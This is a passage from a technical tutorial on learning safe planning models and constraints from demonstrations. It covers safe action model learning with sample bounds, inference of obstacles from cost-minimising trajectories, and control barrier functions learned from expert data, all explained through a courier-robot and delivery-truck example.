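| Unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | package at C |

The package's location is an unnecessary precondition for the two drives, since a truck can move regardless of where the package is. A second trajectory shows the same drives with the package elsewhere, so the learner drops that precondition from both. The planner can now solve any task that needs only these four actions, including tasks that pass through states nobody recorded. The courier robot could not generalise this way because it assumed no structure.

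### Why every plan works

The planner treats the learned model as if it were the real one. Three steps show that every plan it finds will succeed.

1. An action's real preconditions were true every time a demonstrator took it, so they are all among the learned ones. If the learned model permits an action, the action is really possible.
2. Every learned effect is real, because in classical planning only the action could have changed the fact.
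3. The learner may have missed a real effect. In that case the fact was already true every time a demonstrator took the action, since otherwise some record would show it change. It is therefore a learned precondition, and it will already be true whenever the planner uses the action.

Suppose driving to C switches on the headlights, but they were already on in every record. The learned model omits this effect, but it allows driving to C only with the headlights on, so its predictions are still correct. Each step of a plan leads to the predicted state, and the last step reaches the goal.

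The proof does not depend on how many trajectories there are or where they came from. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no other safe learner could allow an action in more states. Any fact that was true every time an action was recorded might be a real precondition, so a learner that dropped it could be unsafe.

The proof depends on how an engineer describes the state. Suppose the depot forbids the truck to leave A while the package is at C, and the records show the truck leaving A twice, once with the package at B and once with it on board. The two states have no package location in common, so the learner drops that variable from the preconditions and permits the forbidden departure. The real rule, "package not at C", is not a value of any variable, so it lies outside the hypothesis class. Juba and colleagues describe states by yes-or-no facts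 and their negations, so "package not at C" is a fact that was true in both records, and the learner keeps it. This safer description has more facts, so the learner needs more data to eliminate the irrelevant ones.

### How many trajectories make the planner useful

A safe planner may still find no plan for a problem that has one. Stern and Juba therefore ask for approximate completeness: with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded trajectories, the planner solves a new solvable problem with probability at least 1 − ε. New problems must come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Their theorem says that m trajectories are enough if

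**m ≥ ((2 ln d)|A|/ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)),**

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables and d is the largest number of values that any variable can take.

The proof supposes that each new problem comes with a demonstrator's solution that is not given to the planner. If the learned model permits this solution, the planner has at least one plan to find. The model can rule out the solution for two reasons.

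**The solution may use an action that is missing from the records.** Call an action useful if it appears in a random trajectory with probability at least ε/(2|A|). The probability that all m recorded trajectories miss a given useful action is at most e^(−εm/(2|A|)), and the theorem's m is large enough to make this less than δ/(2|A|). Summing over the useful actions, the records contain all of them with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Each of the other actions appears with probability less than ε/(2|A|), so a new solution uses at least one of them with probability at most ε/2.

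**The learned preconditions may be too strict.** If a particular list of preconditions for all the actions would block a useful step in at least a share ε/2 of new solutions, the learner can end up with that list only if none of the m trajectories contained a step it would block. This has probability at most (1 − ε/2)ᵐ. Stern and Juba count at most d^(|X||A|) possible lists, and the theorem's m is large enough to keep the probability of learning any such overly strict list below δ/2.

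The count in the second part is slightly too low. With d values per variable, it allows d^|X| sets of preconditions for an action, which omits the possibility that a variable does not matter. The correct number is (d + 1)^|X|, or 25 instead of 16 for the truck. The formula's requirement is still large enough for the truck, but not in every case. With twelve actions, yes-or-no variables and δ = 0.05, it becomes too small at fifteen variables. Replacing ln d with ln(d + 1) corrects the theorem and raises the requirement by at most 59 per cent. A 2021 paper by Juba and colleagues avoids the problem by counting three options for each fact: required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant.

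For the truck, with twelve actions, two variables, four values, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 3,630 trajectories. The worked example uses three trajectories chosen to be informative, and the first two are enough to correct the four actions in the table. The theorem has to cover all twelve actions and every possible distribution, including one in which a useful action appears only once in 240 trajectories.

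Part of the gap also arises because the formula is loose. The first half of the proof requires 1,482 trajectories and the second, with the corrected count, requires 847, so 1,482 are enough for both. Fewer are needed to bound the average probability of failure. For a given action and variable, at most one of m + 1 trajectories can be the sole exception to a value that all the others share. With at least two variables, at most |A||X| of the trajectories therefore contain a step that the model learned from the others would block. The probability that a new problem is unsolvable in the learned model is thus at most |A||X|/(m + 1) on average, and this bound falls to 10 per cent at 239 trajectories.

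*Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) proves that no safe learner can avoid growth of this order. In the worst case, a safe learner needs a number of trajectories at least proportional to (number of facts × number of actions + ln(1/δ))/ε. The proof uses problems in which a particular action must switch on a particular flag. A safe learner cannot know that the action switches the flag on unless a trajectory shows the action being used while the flag is off, so each pair of action and flag needs its own example.

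### What "no plan found" means

A planner may find no plan because the problem is unsolvable or because it has learned too little. Stern and Juba use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each. If a share μ of problems is solvable and the planner fails to solve a share ε of those, then a problem it fails on is solvable with probability εμ/(1 − (1 − ε)μ). With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 47 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent requires an ε of about 0.006 and roughly seventeen times as many trajectories.

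*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) tracks all the action models consistent with the demonstrations and derives a pessimistic and an optimistic model from them. The pessimistic model permits only steps that are certain to work. The optimistic model is complete, meaning it allows every plan that really works. If an exhaustive search of the optimistic model finds no plan, the problem is impossible. If only the optimistic model has a plan, more data is needed to determine whether the problem can be solved.

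The demonstrators' ability also limits the guarantee. If the records come from a program that runs out of time on hard problems, ε is the share of problems that the program could solve but the new planner cannot.

### Lifted actions and larger worlds

The truck's twelve actions come from applying three actions (drive, load and unload) to different objects. A lifted action model describes each of the three once, with parameters. "Drive (truck, from, to)" requires the truck to be at "from" and puts it at "to". Juba and colleagues adapt the learning rules to lifted models and call the method Safe Action Model (SAM) learning.

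In their version of the example, the truck drives from A to B and then from B to C in one trajectory, which is enough to learn the correct model of driving between any two places. A second trajectory shows loading and a third adds unloading, so eight recorded steps give the complete model. A learner that treats each combination of action and objects separately would need more data, because it cannot learn about unloading at A from a record of unloading at C.

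The new bound on the number of trajectories is

**m ≥ (1/ε) × (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).**

K counts the ways in which the general facts can apply to the general actions' parameters. "Truck at location" applies to driving in two ways, since the location may be "from" or "to", and to loading and unloading in one way each. "Package on truck" applies to loading and unloading in one way each, so K = 6. With ε = δ = 0.05, Juba and colleagues arrive at 324 trajectories. Their loading action also refers to the package's location, a third general fact that they don't count. Including it gives K = 8 and 412 trajectories.

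The number of objects does not appear in the bound. As locations are added, the two theorems diverge quickly, as this comparison for ε = δ = 0.05 shows:

| Locations | Separate actions | Trajectories, separate actions | Trajectories, lifted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7,258 | 412 |
| 10 | 110 | about 149,000 | 412 |
| 100 | 10,100 | about 38 million | 412 |

This saving depends on the strong assumption that an action's preconditions mention only its parameters. "Drive" has no package parameter, so the lifted learner cannot learn the rule against leaving A while the package is at C. If the depot has such a rule, the learner will permit violations however many trajectories it is trained on.

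The basic method also assumes that each parameter of an action refers to a different object. If two parameters refer to the same object in a recorded action, the learner cannot determine which parameter an effect belongs to. An extended version of SAM learning stays safe by permitting the action only where this ambiguity makes no difference, but the model it produces for the planner can be exponentially large.

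Juba and colleagues tested the basic SAM learning method on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including block stacking and sliding-tile puzzles. They gave it one recorded step at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the real one. One trajectory was enough in every domain except Parking, which took two. FAMA, an earlier learning program without a safety guarantee, also recovered every model but needed up to four trajectories. On the largest Floortile problem, SAM learning took 16 steps and FAMA took 52.

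These results suggest that ordinary planning problems are far easier than the worst case. But the experimenters knew when to stop only because they had the real model to compare with. A user with two trajectories and no real model would have to rely on the bound or test the planner on new problems.

### Hidden facts, triggers and numbers

Classical planning assumes that the records show every fact, actions always have the same effects, and each fact is yes-or-no or takes one of a few values. Later work relaxes these assumptions one at a time. It usually keeps some form of safety, but often needs a new restriction to keep a polynomial bound on the number of trajectories.

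**Hidden facts.** If the records never show whether a fact is true, a safe learner can never permit any action, because the action might depend on that fact. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, therefore assume that whenever an action is taken while a fact it does not depend on is false, the records show that fact both before and after the action with probability at least η. Their simpler algorithm applies the learning rules only to facts recorded both before and after an action. With |F| facts, it needs (1/(εη)) × (2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln(1/δ)) trajectories, which is still polynomial.

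The experiments covered ten domains. When each value was visible with probability 0.3, the steps needed to learn the preconditions rose from 4 to 42 in the Ferry domain and from 6 to 55 in Sokoban. At a visibility of 0.1, they rose to 355 and 563. These increases are close to what the theory predicts, because both values are visible together only 9 per cent of the time at 0.3 and 1 per cent at 0.1. Every step that the safe model permitted was valid, meaning that its preconditions really held, but as few as 77 per cent of the steps that FAMA permitted were valid. The safe model permitted between 80 and 100 per cent of the valid steps.

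Some actions have conditional effects, which occur only in certain states. For example, a flu medicine might cause an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, prove that learning a useful safe model may then take exponentially many samples. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a state, the effect could occur in only one of about a million states, and a safe learner has to avoid every state where it might occur.

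If an engineer can limit the trigger to at most n facts, the problem becomes tractable. With n = 2 and the same twenty facts, there are only 801 candidate triggers, including the case of no condition. The algorithm eliminates candidates that contradict the records. It then permits the action if no remaining candidate holds, if the effect is already present, or if all remaining candidates hold and the algorithm has seen the effect. In benchmark tests, the learned models solved most problems in most domains.

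Preconditions can also involve quantities, such as "fuel used plus load must stay below 40". If the weights in such a sum are unknown, the rule is a half-space, which the circle example showed cannot be learned from any fixed number of permitted examples. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) accordingly reports that the worst-case sample complexity of its algorithm, N-SAM, scales poorly. Before N-SAM can use an action with k relevant quantities, it also needs observations of that action in at least k + 1 states that do not all lie in a lower-dimensional slice. For two quantities, this means three points that are not on one line. An improved version, N-SAM*, can use an action after a single observation. Both work well on standard benchmarks, and N-SAM* did much better than N-SAM in two domains.

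### Chance and teamwork

When effects are random, the learner cannot be certain what an action will do. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, learn preconditions as before, so the planner still never attempts an impossible action. They also calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each effect. For example, if a side effect has not appeared in 1,000 chances, its probability is at most 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Safety now means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all these intervals contain the true probabilities.

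Demonstrators no longer have to succeed every time. If their policies reach the goal with probability p, then with enough data the learned model supports policies that reach it with probability at least p − ε. A polynomial number of trajectories is sufficient, growing with the square of the number of actions, the cube of the number of facts and roughly 1/ε⁴. For the truck with seven yes-or-no facts, four-step plans, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that number is about 430 trillion. The paper reports no experiments.

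Juba and Stern also assume that an action's effects occur independently. A truck that sometimes fails to start violates this assumption, because leaving A and arriving at B either both happen or neither does. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop the assumption and require instead that each action has only a few possible sets of effects. Their bound is polynomial when the number of sets is at most a constant, and their learner permits actions only where its model of the outcomes is accurate.

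Several agents acting at once create a different ambiguity. If one customer of an online shop buys an item while another browses it, and the item's status changes, the record does not show which action changed it. The 2026 lower bound of Mordoch, Karat and colleagues is exponential in the number of agents that act together. With ten agents that have four actions each, there are 7,680 possible combinations when three act at a time. If two actions always occur together, no amount of data will show which effects each one causes, so the basic multi-agent algorithm might never permit either. An extended version treats the pair as a single joint action. In benchmark tests, both versions did at least as well as a learner that discards records of simultaneous actions, and the extended version did much better than the basic one in some domains.

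### When new problems differ from the demonstrated ones

Approximate completeness depends on new problems coming from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Suppose the package starts at B in every recorded delivery, but at A in a new problem. A learner that treats pick-ups at A and B as separate actions has no examples of a pick-up at A, so its planner finds no plan. A lifted learner treats them as one action with different locations, so it can use the examples at B to handle the new problem. Neither learner can solve it if the records contain no pick-ups.

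None of these failures makes a plan unsafe, because the soundness proof does not depend on the distribution of problems. If each kind of problem is at most C times as common among the new problems as among the demonstrated ones, the planner fails to solve a new solvable problem with probability at most C × ε. In the earlier bound for an ordinary classifier, H × C × ε, the same kind of ratio multiplied the chance of a violation, whereas here it multiplies only the chance of finding no plan. If the new problems are of a kind that nobody ever demonstrated, C is infinite and the planner may solve none of them, but any plan it does find will work. Finding no plan can still be harmful, as it would be for a patient whose nano-bots never deliver the drug.

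The safety guarantee fails when the actions change or the records are wrong. If new trucks need a key that the old ones did not, the learned preconditions leave it out. A single sensor error can also permanently delete a real precondition. Juba and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to random errors if all facts have the same error rate or the rates are known, although safety would then hold only with high probability. They argue that safe learning is probably impossible if actions have random effects and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts.

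All these methods need records of someone acting successfully. Where there are none, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, let the agent collect its own. Their algorithm, NOAM, keeps a cautious model and an optimistic one that guides exploration, and it learns from both failed and successful actions. In several numeric benchmark domains, the learned models were good enough to solve most problems. This approach suits a simulator or a workshop where failures do little harm, but it doesn't meet the requirement that led Stern and Juba to rely on demonstrations, which is that the agent must avoid failures.

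## Inferring obstacles from cost-minimising robot trajectories

Stern and Juba's learner uses only the fact that a demonstrated plan worked. People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually also try to keep the path short or the effort low. If they found the best permitted trajectory by that measure, every better one must have been forbidden, so safe demonstrations can provide evidence about places that nobody visited. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this inference into an algorithm for mapping obstacles.

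The learner knows the demonstrators' cost function, how the robot responds to its controls, the limits on those controls, and each task's start and goal. Only the forbidden region is unknown. If a trajectory costs less than the demonstration and obeys every known rule, at least one of its states must be forbidden, because otherwise the demonstration would not have been optimal. Kim and colleagues treat high-reward behaviour that an expert avoids as probably forbidden, but that conclusion is certain when the cost is known and the expert is optimal.

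### Three deliveries

Suppose the couriers make as few moves as possible. The learner does not know which of the floor's fifteen cells are sound, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible forbidden sets.

One courier goes from A2 to E2 along row 3, in six moves. The only shorter route takes four moves along row 2, through B2, C2 and D2. At least one of those cells is forbidden, but the learner cannot identify which.

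A second courier makes the same delivery through B2, B3, C3, D3 and D2. B2 and D2 are therefore safe, so C2 must be forbidden, because otherwise the courier would have taken the lower-cost route through it. C1 remains undecided because no lower-cost route from A2 to E2 passes through it.

A third courier carries a parcel from B1 to D1 and also takes six moves, going up to row 3 and back down. The direct route through C1 would take two moves, and B1 and D1 are both allowed, so C1 is forbidden as well.

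| After delivery | Cells known to be safe | Cells proved forbidden | Possible forbidden sets, from safe cells alone | Possible forbidden sets, with cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 256 | 224 |
| 2 | 9 | C2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 11 | C1, C2 | 16 | 4 |

Chou and colleagues make a similar count on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle and diagonal moves. The cells visited in four demonstrations reduce about 34 million possible obstacles to 256, and the lower-cost trajectories reduce these to three. The three differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. More demonstrations would not show which of the two cells are forbidden, because no task has a lower-cost trajectory that enters only one of them.

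### Sampling cheaper trajectories

A computer can list every cheaper route on a small floor, but a robot moving through continuous space has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues therefore draw a sample of them with a method called hit-and-run. It treats a whole trajectory, with all its states and controls, as a single point in a space of many dimensions. The trajectories that cost less than the demonstration and obey the known rules form a region of this space. The sampler explores it in four steps:

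1. Start from any trajectory in the region.
2. Choose a random direction in which to change it.
3. Find how far the trajectory can change in that direction, forwards or backwards, before it costs too much or breaks a known rule.
4. Pick a random point within those limits and repeat from there.

In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the region. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region is an ellipsoid, so step 3 only requires solving a quadratic equation. Other costs require a search along the line, and an irregular region takes more samples to cover.

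A long trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration is weak evidence about the obstacle. If only the first and last of its ten waypoints are known to be safe, we learn only that at least one of the other eight is forbidden. If those eight lie in different cells, this rules out just one in 256 of the possible obstacles. Changing a single waypoint of a demonstration is much more informative. If the change lowers the cost, the new waypoint must be forbidden, which can rule out half of the possible obstacles. The sampler therefore works on short segments of each demonstration. This is valid for costs that add up over time, because a lower-cost segment then lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

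### Finding the cells that must be forbidden

The next step divides the space into grid cells and gives each a value of 0 if it is permitted or 1 if it is forbidden. An integer program, which searches for whole numbers that meet a list of conditions, looks for values such that:

- the cells on each demonstration add up to 0;
- the cells on each cheaper trajectory add up to at least 1.

Every solution is a possible obstacle. To test whether a cell belongs to all of them, the program fixes the cell's value at 0 and searches again. If no solution exists, the program certifies the cell as forbidden.

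On a grid with no further assumptions, this test certifies a cell as forbidden exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some lower-cost trajectory, as C2 was. Otherwise, the cell could be permitted and every other unvisited cell forbidden without violating any of the conditions.

This method cannot certify any unvisited cell as safe, because treating all unvisited cells as forbidden always meets the conditions. The lower-cost trajectories help identify obstacles, but they do not enlarge the certified-safe set. That set is still the tightest fit, and expanding it takes as many walks as before.

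### Avoiding known obstacles is not enough

The method labels each cell certified safe, certified forbidden or undecided. Every cell certified forbidden really is forbidden, but many other forbidden cells may remain undecided. After the first two deliveries, for example, the method has certified only C2 as rotten. If the robot then plans a trip from B1 to D1 that avoids only C2, it takes the direct route through C1 and falls.

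A safe plan must therefore stay within the cells certified safe. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) likewise call a trajectory that only avoids the certified-forbidden region "not definitely unsafe".

The 2018 paper also describes a way to choose one plausible map from the possible maps, by preferring obstacles in which neighbouring cells have the same status. In one experiment, this recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. But the preference is a guess, and the resulting map has no safety guarantee.

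### What no number of demonstrations reveals

Some parts of an obstacle can't be certified as forbidden even with infinitely many demonstrations. Certifying a state as forbidden requires a trajectory that has a lower cost than the demonstration and whose other states are all known to be safe. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the forbidden state must lie within Δx of the obstacle's edge, because the states just before and after it are safe. For example, if the obstacle is a square ten metres across and the robot moves at most half a metre per step, at least 81 per cent of the obstacle can never be certified. As the time step shrinks to zero, only the obstacle's boundary can be learned.

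The uncertain interior is harmless by itself, because a robot that starts outside has to land in the outer layer before it can go deeper. But parts of the outer layer are usually uncertain too. A robot that minimises path length moves straight along a flat wall, and shifting one waypoint into the wall would lengthen the path, so no shorter trajectory tests the middle of a long wall. The robot's dynamics can also prevent tests. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, no other trajectory can be compared with the demonstration.

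If a grid cell contains both safe and forbidden points, a demonstration through the safe part certifies the whole cell as safe. The guarantee therefore requires the obstacle's edges to line up with the cells' edges. Smaller cells reduce the possible mismatch, but each demonstration then covers a smaller share of them. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. At ten cells per quantity, two quantities need 100 cells and six need a million.

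For continuous motion, the program checks each lower-cost trajectory only at selected moments. If the trajectory crosses the obstacle between two checks, the program may wrongly certify a safe cell as forbidden. Checking the trajectory at least once in every cell it crosses prevents this. Without those checks, the error can extend as far from the obstacle as the robot could travel during the sampled segment. On a grid, such errors make the robot less useful but not less safe, and a later demonstration through the cell corrects them.

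In the experiments, the region the method certified as forbidden tended to be much smaller than the true obstacle. Sampling was slow, taking about two hours for a simulated car. The method worked best when the constraint depended on a single quantity. For example, one demonstration was enough to recover the exact slope limit for a robot that slips on steep ground.

### What a known shape adds

If the learner knows something about the obstacle's shape, lower-cost trajectories can also enlarge the certified-safe set. Suppose it knows that the courier floor has only one hole and that the hole is rectangular. This knowledge did not help a learner that had only the safe walks. But a learner that also uses the lower-cost routes can infer from the first two deliveries that the hole contains C2. The hole cannot extend to either side or upwards, because B2, D2 and C3 are sound, so it is either C2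 alone or C1 and C2.

In both cases A1, B1, D1 and E1 are sound, although no courier has visited them. Two deliveries are enough for the robot to fetch the battery from A1 and the better parcel from E1. The robot that treated only visited cells as sound needed 299 walks just to be reasonably sure of access to E1.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) applies this idea to boxes and other flat-sided shapes in continuous space. The method considers every obstacle of the assumed form that fits the data. It certifies a point as safe if none of these candidates contains it, certifies it as forbidden if all of them do, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If the assumed form is right and the demonstrations are optimal, the true obstacle is always one of the candidates, so every certification is correct. As with the tightest-fit rule,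 this holds for any number of demonstrations. The method can also find the largest entirely safe cube around a chosen point, which gives a planner whole volumes to work with.

The guarantee fails if there are more obstacles than the learner allows for. If E1 were also rotten, the one-hole learner would still certify it as safe, and the robot would fall there. When the number of boxes is unknown, the program starts with one and adds more until some arrangement fits the data. It may still use too few boxes, because the data contain no evidence of an obstacle that no demonstration came near.

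Allowing for too many boxes is safe but leaves more of the space undecided. On the courier floor, a second hole could be at any unvisited cell, so allowing for one would again confine the robot to the nine cells it has seen. The extra usefulness therefore depends on someone knowing a low upper limit on the number of obstacles.

The 2019 experiments needed few demonstrations:

| Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | What the method recovered |
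|---|---|---|
| U-shaped obstacle, number of boxes unknown | 6 | A fitted obstacle identical to the true one |
| Six limits on a quadrotor's angular velocity | 2 | The safe and forbidden regions, exactly |
| Twelve limits on a robot arm's position and angle | 7 | Both regions, almost exactly |
| Box that a pushed block must avoid | 2 | Both regions, closely |

The experimenters chose these demonstrations to be informative about the constraint, so the counts show what a helpful teacher can achieve. In a second test on the U-shape, they used 35 demonstrations with random starts and goals. These covered more of the safe region but less of the obstacle, because many never came near it. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper proves how many demonstrations are enough.

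### Imperfect demonstrators

People rarely find the lowest-cost trajectory. Suppose a demonstration has cost c, known to be at most 1 + δ times the optimum, where δ now measures suboptimality instead of a failure probability. Then only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) must be forbidden. For a six-move delivery with δ = 0.25, the limit is 4.8 moves, so the four-move route must be forbidden and we can still conclude that C2 is rotten. With δ = 0.5, the limit is exactly four moves, so the four-move route may be allowed and we can conclude nothing from the delivery.

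Chou and colleagues also try a softer rule on driving-simulator recordings of people steering around a box and between trees. The rule treats any trajectory that costs less than 0.9c as certainly forbidden. Between 0.9c and c, the assumed probability that a trajectory is forbidden falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it is 0.5 at 0.95c. The resulting probability map had the largest error of all the paper's experiments.

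If demonstrators are worse than the learner assumes, the learner will mark safe places as forbidden. On a grid, this error cannot make a cautious plan unsafe, because only visited cells count as safe, but it can when the learner relies on knowing the obstacle's shape. Suppose the floor's only hole is at E1, but the couriers avoid C2 out of habit. A learner that knows there is just one hole places it at C2 and certifies E1 as safe.

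### Uncertain costs

The 2020 paper on cost uncertainty handles demonstrators whose cost function is only partly known. It also requires each trajectory to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would lower its cost. The method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities for constrained optimisation. Roughly, if moving part of a trajectory in some direction would lower the cost, a constraint must be blocking that direction.

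The program considers every combination of cost function and obstacle that meets these conditions, without sampling lower-cost trajectories. It certifies a point only if the point has the same status under every combination. The certified regions are again correct if the form of the constraint is known exactly and the demonstrations are locally optimal.

However, local optimality is weaker evidence. In one example, a wall of zero thickness touching the middle of each path could explain the demonstrators' detours. Chou and colleagues therefore could not certify any area as safe or forbidden, whereas global optimality would have let them certify part of the obstacle.

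The effect of cost uncertainty depends more on the behaviour it allows than on the number of unknown parameters. In a two-dimensional test, two cost weights could each lie anywhere between −5 and 5. That range allowed for demonstrators who were trying to make their paths as long as possible, and the method certified nothing. With twenty unknown weights that all had to be positive, the method recovered both regions completely.

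The method also worked on a robot arm that serves drinks, where it recovered all fifteen unknown limits from five imperfect human demonstrations. The safety proof, however, does not cover imperfect demonstrations. The more recent *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) studies how to choose informative demonstrations, but still assumes that each one is locally optimal.

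### Probabilities over possible constraints

The certified-safe set can be so small or fragmented that no useful plan fits inside it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore allows some risk. The learner first treats all values of the constraint's parameters as equally likely, then discards those that the demonstrations rule out. A plan is safe with probability 0.9 if it satisfies the constraints for 90 per cent of the remaining parameter values, measured by volume.

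In one test, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. After one demonstration, no plan could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit. The best initial plan satisfied 69.1 per cent of them, and the quadrotor switched to a backup plan whenever its sensors detected a violation. It averaged 0.54 violations per task, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided little more than the region certified as forbidden.

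This probability describes the learner's uncertainty about the constraint given the demonstrations it has, whereas the δ in a PAC guarantee refers to the draw of the demonstrations. If large obstacles are more common in reality than the learner assumes, plans rated 90 per cent safe will fail more than one time in ten. In 500,000 simulated trials, the numbers of violations closely matched the predictions, but the constraints in those trials were drawn from the distribution the learner assumed.

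Gathering information during a task can let a robot stay safe with a lower-cost plan. In a maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size. A plan confined to the certified-safe region had a cost of 6.29. An adaptive planner reduced the average cost to 1.28 by heading for probable gaps, scanning them with a laser and making sure it could always brake in time.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, remove the need for a known shape, which helps with obstacles such as trees that would take many boxes to describe. They assume the constraint is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The KKT conditions identify points where a demonstration touches the constraint's boundary and limit which way the boundary can face there.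 The planner then looks for a trajectory that satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over functions drawn from the Gaussian process after it has been conditioned on these data. If the real boundary has a sharp corner that is very unlikely under the chosen process, the actual risk can exceed δ.

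## Certifying a controller from densely sampled safe trajectories

A moving robot can be in a permitted place and already be unable to avoid a forbidden one. Suppose the courier robot is heading for a wall at 3 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, so if it is 1 metre from the wall, a collision is already unavoidable. A map of permitted places, such as the one Chou and colleagues infer, does not show this. Control engineers therefore look for a set of states, including speed, that a robot can stay inside indefinitely.

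In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) use an expert's recorded states and commands to learn a set of safe states that a controller can keep the system inside. They require every state in the region they certify to be close to at least one data point.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

The method assumes known dynamics, with the state x changing at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the robot receives the command u. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the certified set C contains the states where h is at least zero. C is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts in C stays in C.

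A function h is a valid control barrier function if, at every state in a region around C, some available command satisfies

**rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),**

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Deep inside C, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A suitably smooth controller that always obeys this inequality therefore never leaves C.

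Suppose the command sets the robot's speed directly and h is the distance to the wall in metres. With α(h) = h, the robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at no more than 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. It can keep getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

A safety filter uses the inequality to correct commands from any other controller. At each moment, it finds the command closest to the requested one among those that satisfy the inequality. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time. If a planner requests 1.5 metres per second at half a metre from the wall, the filter lowers the speed to 0.5, but it leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. Safety depends only on the filter and the barrier function, so the planner can pursue any task and even be badly designed.

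### Learning the barrier

Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius r around each recorded state and call the union of these balls D. They then surround D with a thin layer, fill the layer with computer-generated points and label those points unsafe, though many may be safe. The labels close off the space where there are no data, so the result resembles a tightest fit with some thickness added around each example.

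The learner looks for the smoothest function h, in the sense of having the smallest norm, that meets three requirements:

- h is at least a margin γ_safe at recorded states well inside D.
- h is at most −γ_unsafe at the points in the layer.
- At every recorded state, the expert's own command satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin γ_dyn to spare.

The third requirement determines which demonstrations are useful. The inequality is easiest to satisfy where the expert is moving away from the layer, so Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate how to get away from unsafe states. For example, a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane doesn't show how to return from its edge.

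D must also lie inside the true safe set. Robey and colleagues assume that the safety rule is known, for example as a minimum distance between two aircraft, so an engineer can reduce r or drop recordings that come too close to the limit. The method then learns where the robot can keep obeying that rule. If the rule is unknown, the method must also assume that everything within r of a recorded state is safe, and safe demonstrations cannot test that assumption. With r set to 20 centimetres, a rotten board 10 centimetres from a courier's path would be inside D, and the learner could certify it as safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead combines barrier learning with constraint inference.

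### From sample points to everything between them

The three requirements apply only at sample points, but the robot passes through the states in between. The proof bridges this gap by limiting how quickly the relevant functions can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. Suppose a function q has this property, every state in a region is within r of some sample, and q is at least m at each sample. Then:

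1. Take any state x in the region and a sample xᵢ within r of it.
2. Between xᵢ and x, the value of q falls by at most L·r.
3. So q(x) is at least m − L·r, which is zero or more whenever

**m ≥ L·r.**

Robey and colleagues apply this argument three times. L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, and L_q is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two sides of the barrier inequality when the command is held fixed. The points in the layer have their own spacing, r′.

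| Requirement at the samples | Condition on the margin | What then holds between the samples |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ γ_safe at inner recorded states | γ_safe ≥ L_h·r | h ≥ 0 in the balls around those states |
| h ≤ −γ_unsafe in the layer | γ_unsafe > L_h·r′ | h < 0 throughout the layer |
| Barrier inequality with margin γ_dyn | γ_dyn ≥ L_q·r | Some available command satisfies the inequality everywhere in D |

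In the third row, the available command is the one the expert gave at the nearest recorded state. If all three conditions hold, C contains the balls around the inner states, lies inside D, and can be made forward invariant.

This guarantee holds for every state in C once the spacing and the Lipschitz constants are verified, and it involves no δ or distribution. The samples need not be independent, so consecutive states from one trajectory each count as a full sample.

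Too little data leads to a smaller certified region or no certificate. If the balls around the recorded states do not overlap, the expert's own motion carries the robot out of each ball, and no function can meet the conditions for a certificate. More demonstrations enlarge the certified region, but a certificate that meets the conditions already guarantees safety.

The first two conditions also imply that an inner state is more than r + r′ from every point in the layer, because h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between them. Such a state needs recorded neighbours on all sides. A single straight run has no inner states, however finely someone records it, so the experts' demonstrations have to cover the region in every dimension.

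### A test in two dimensions

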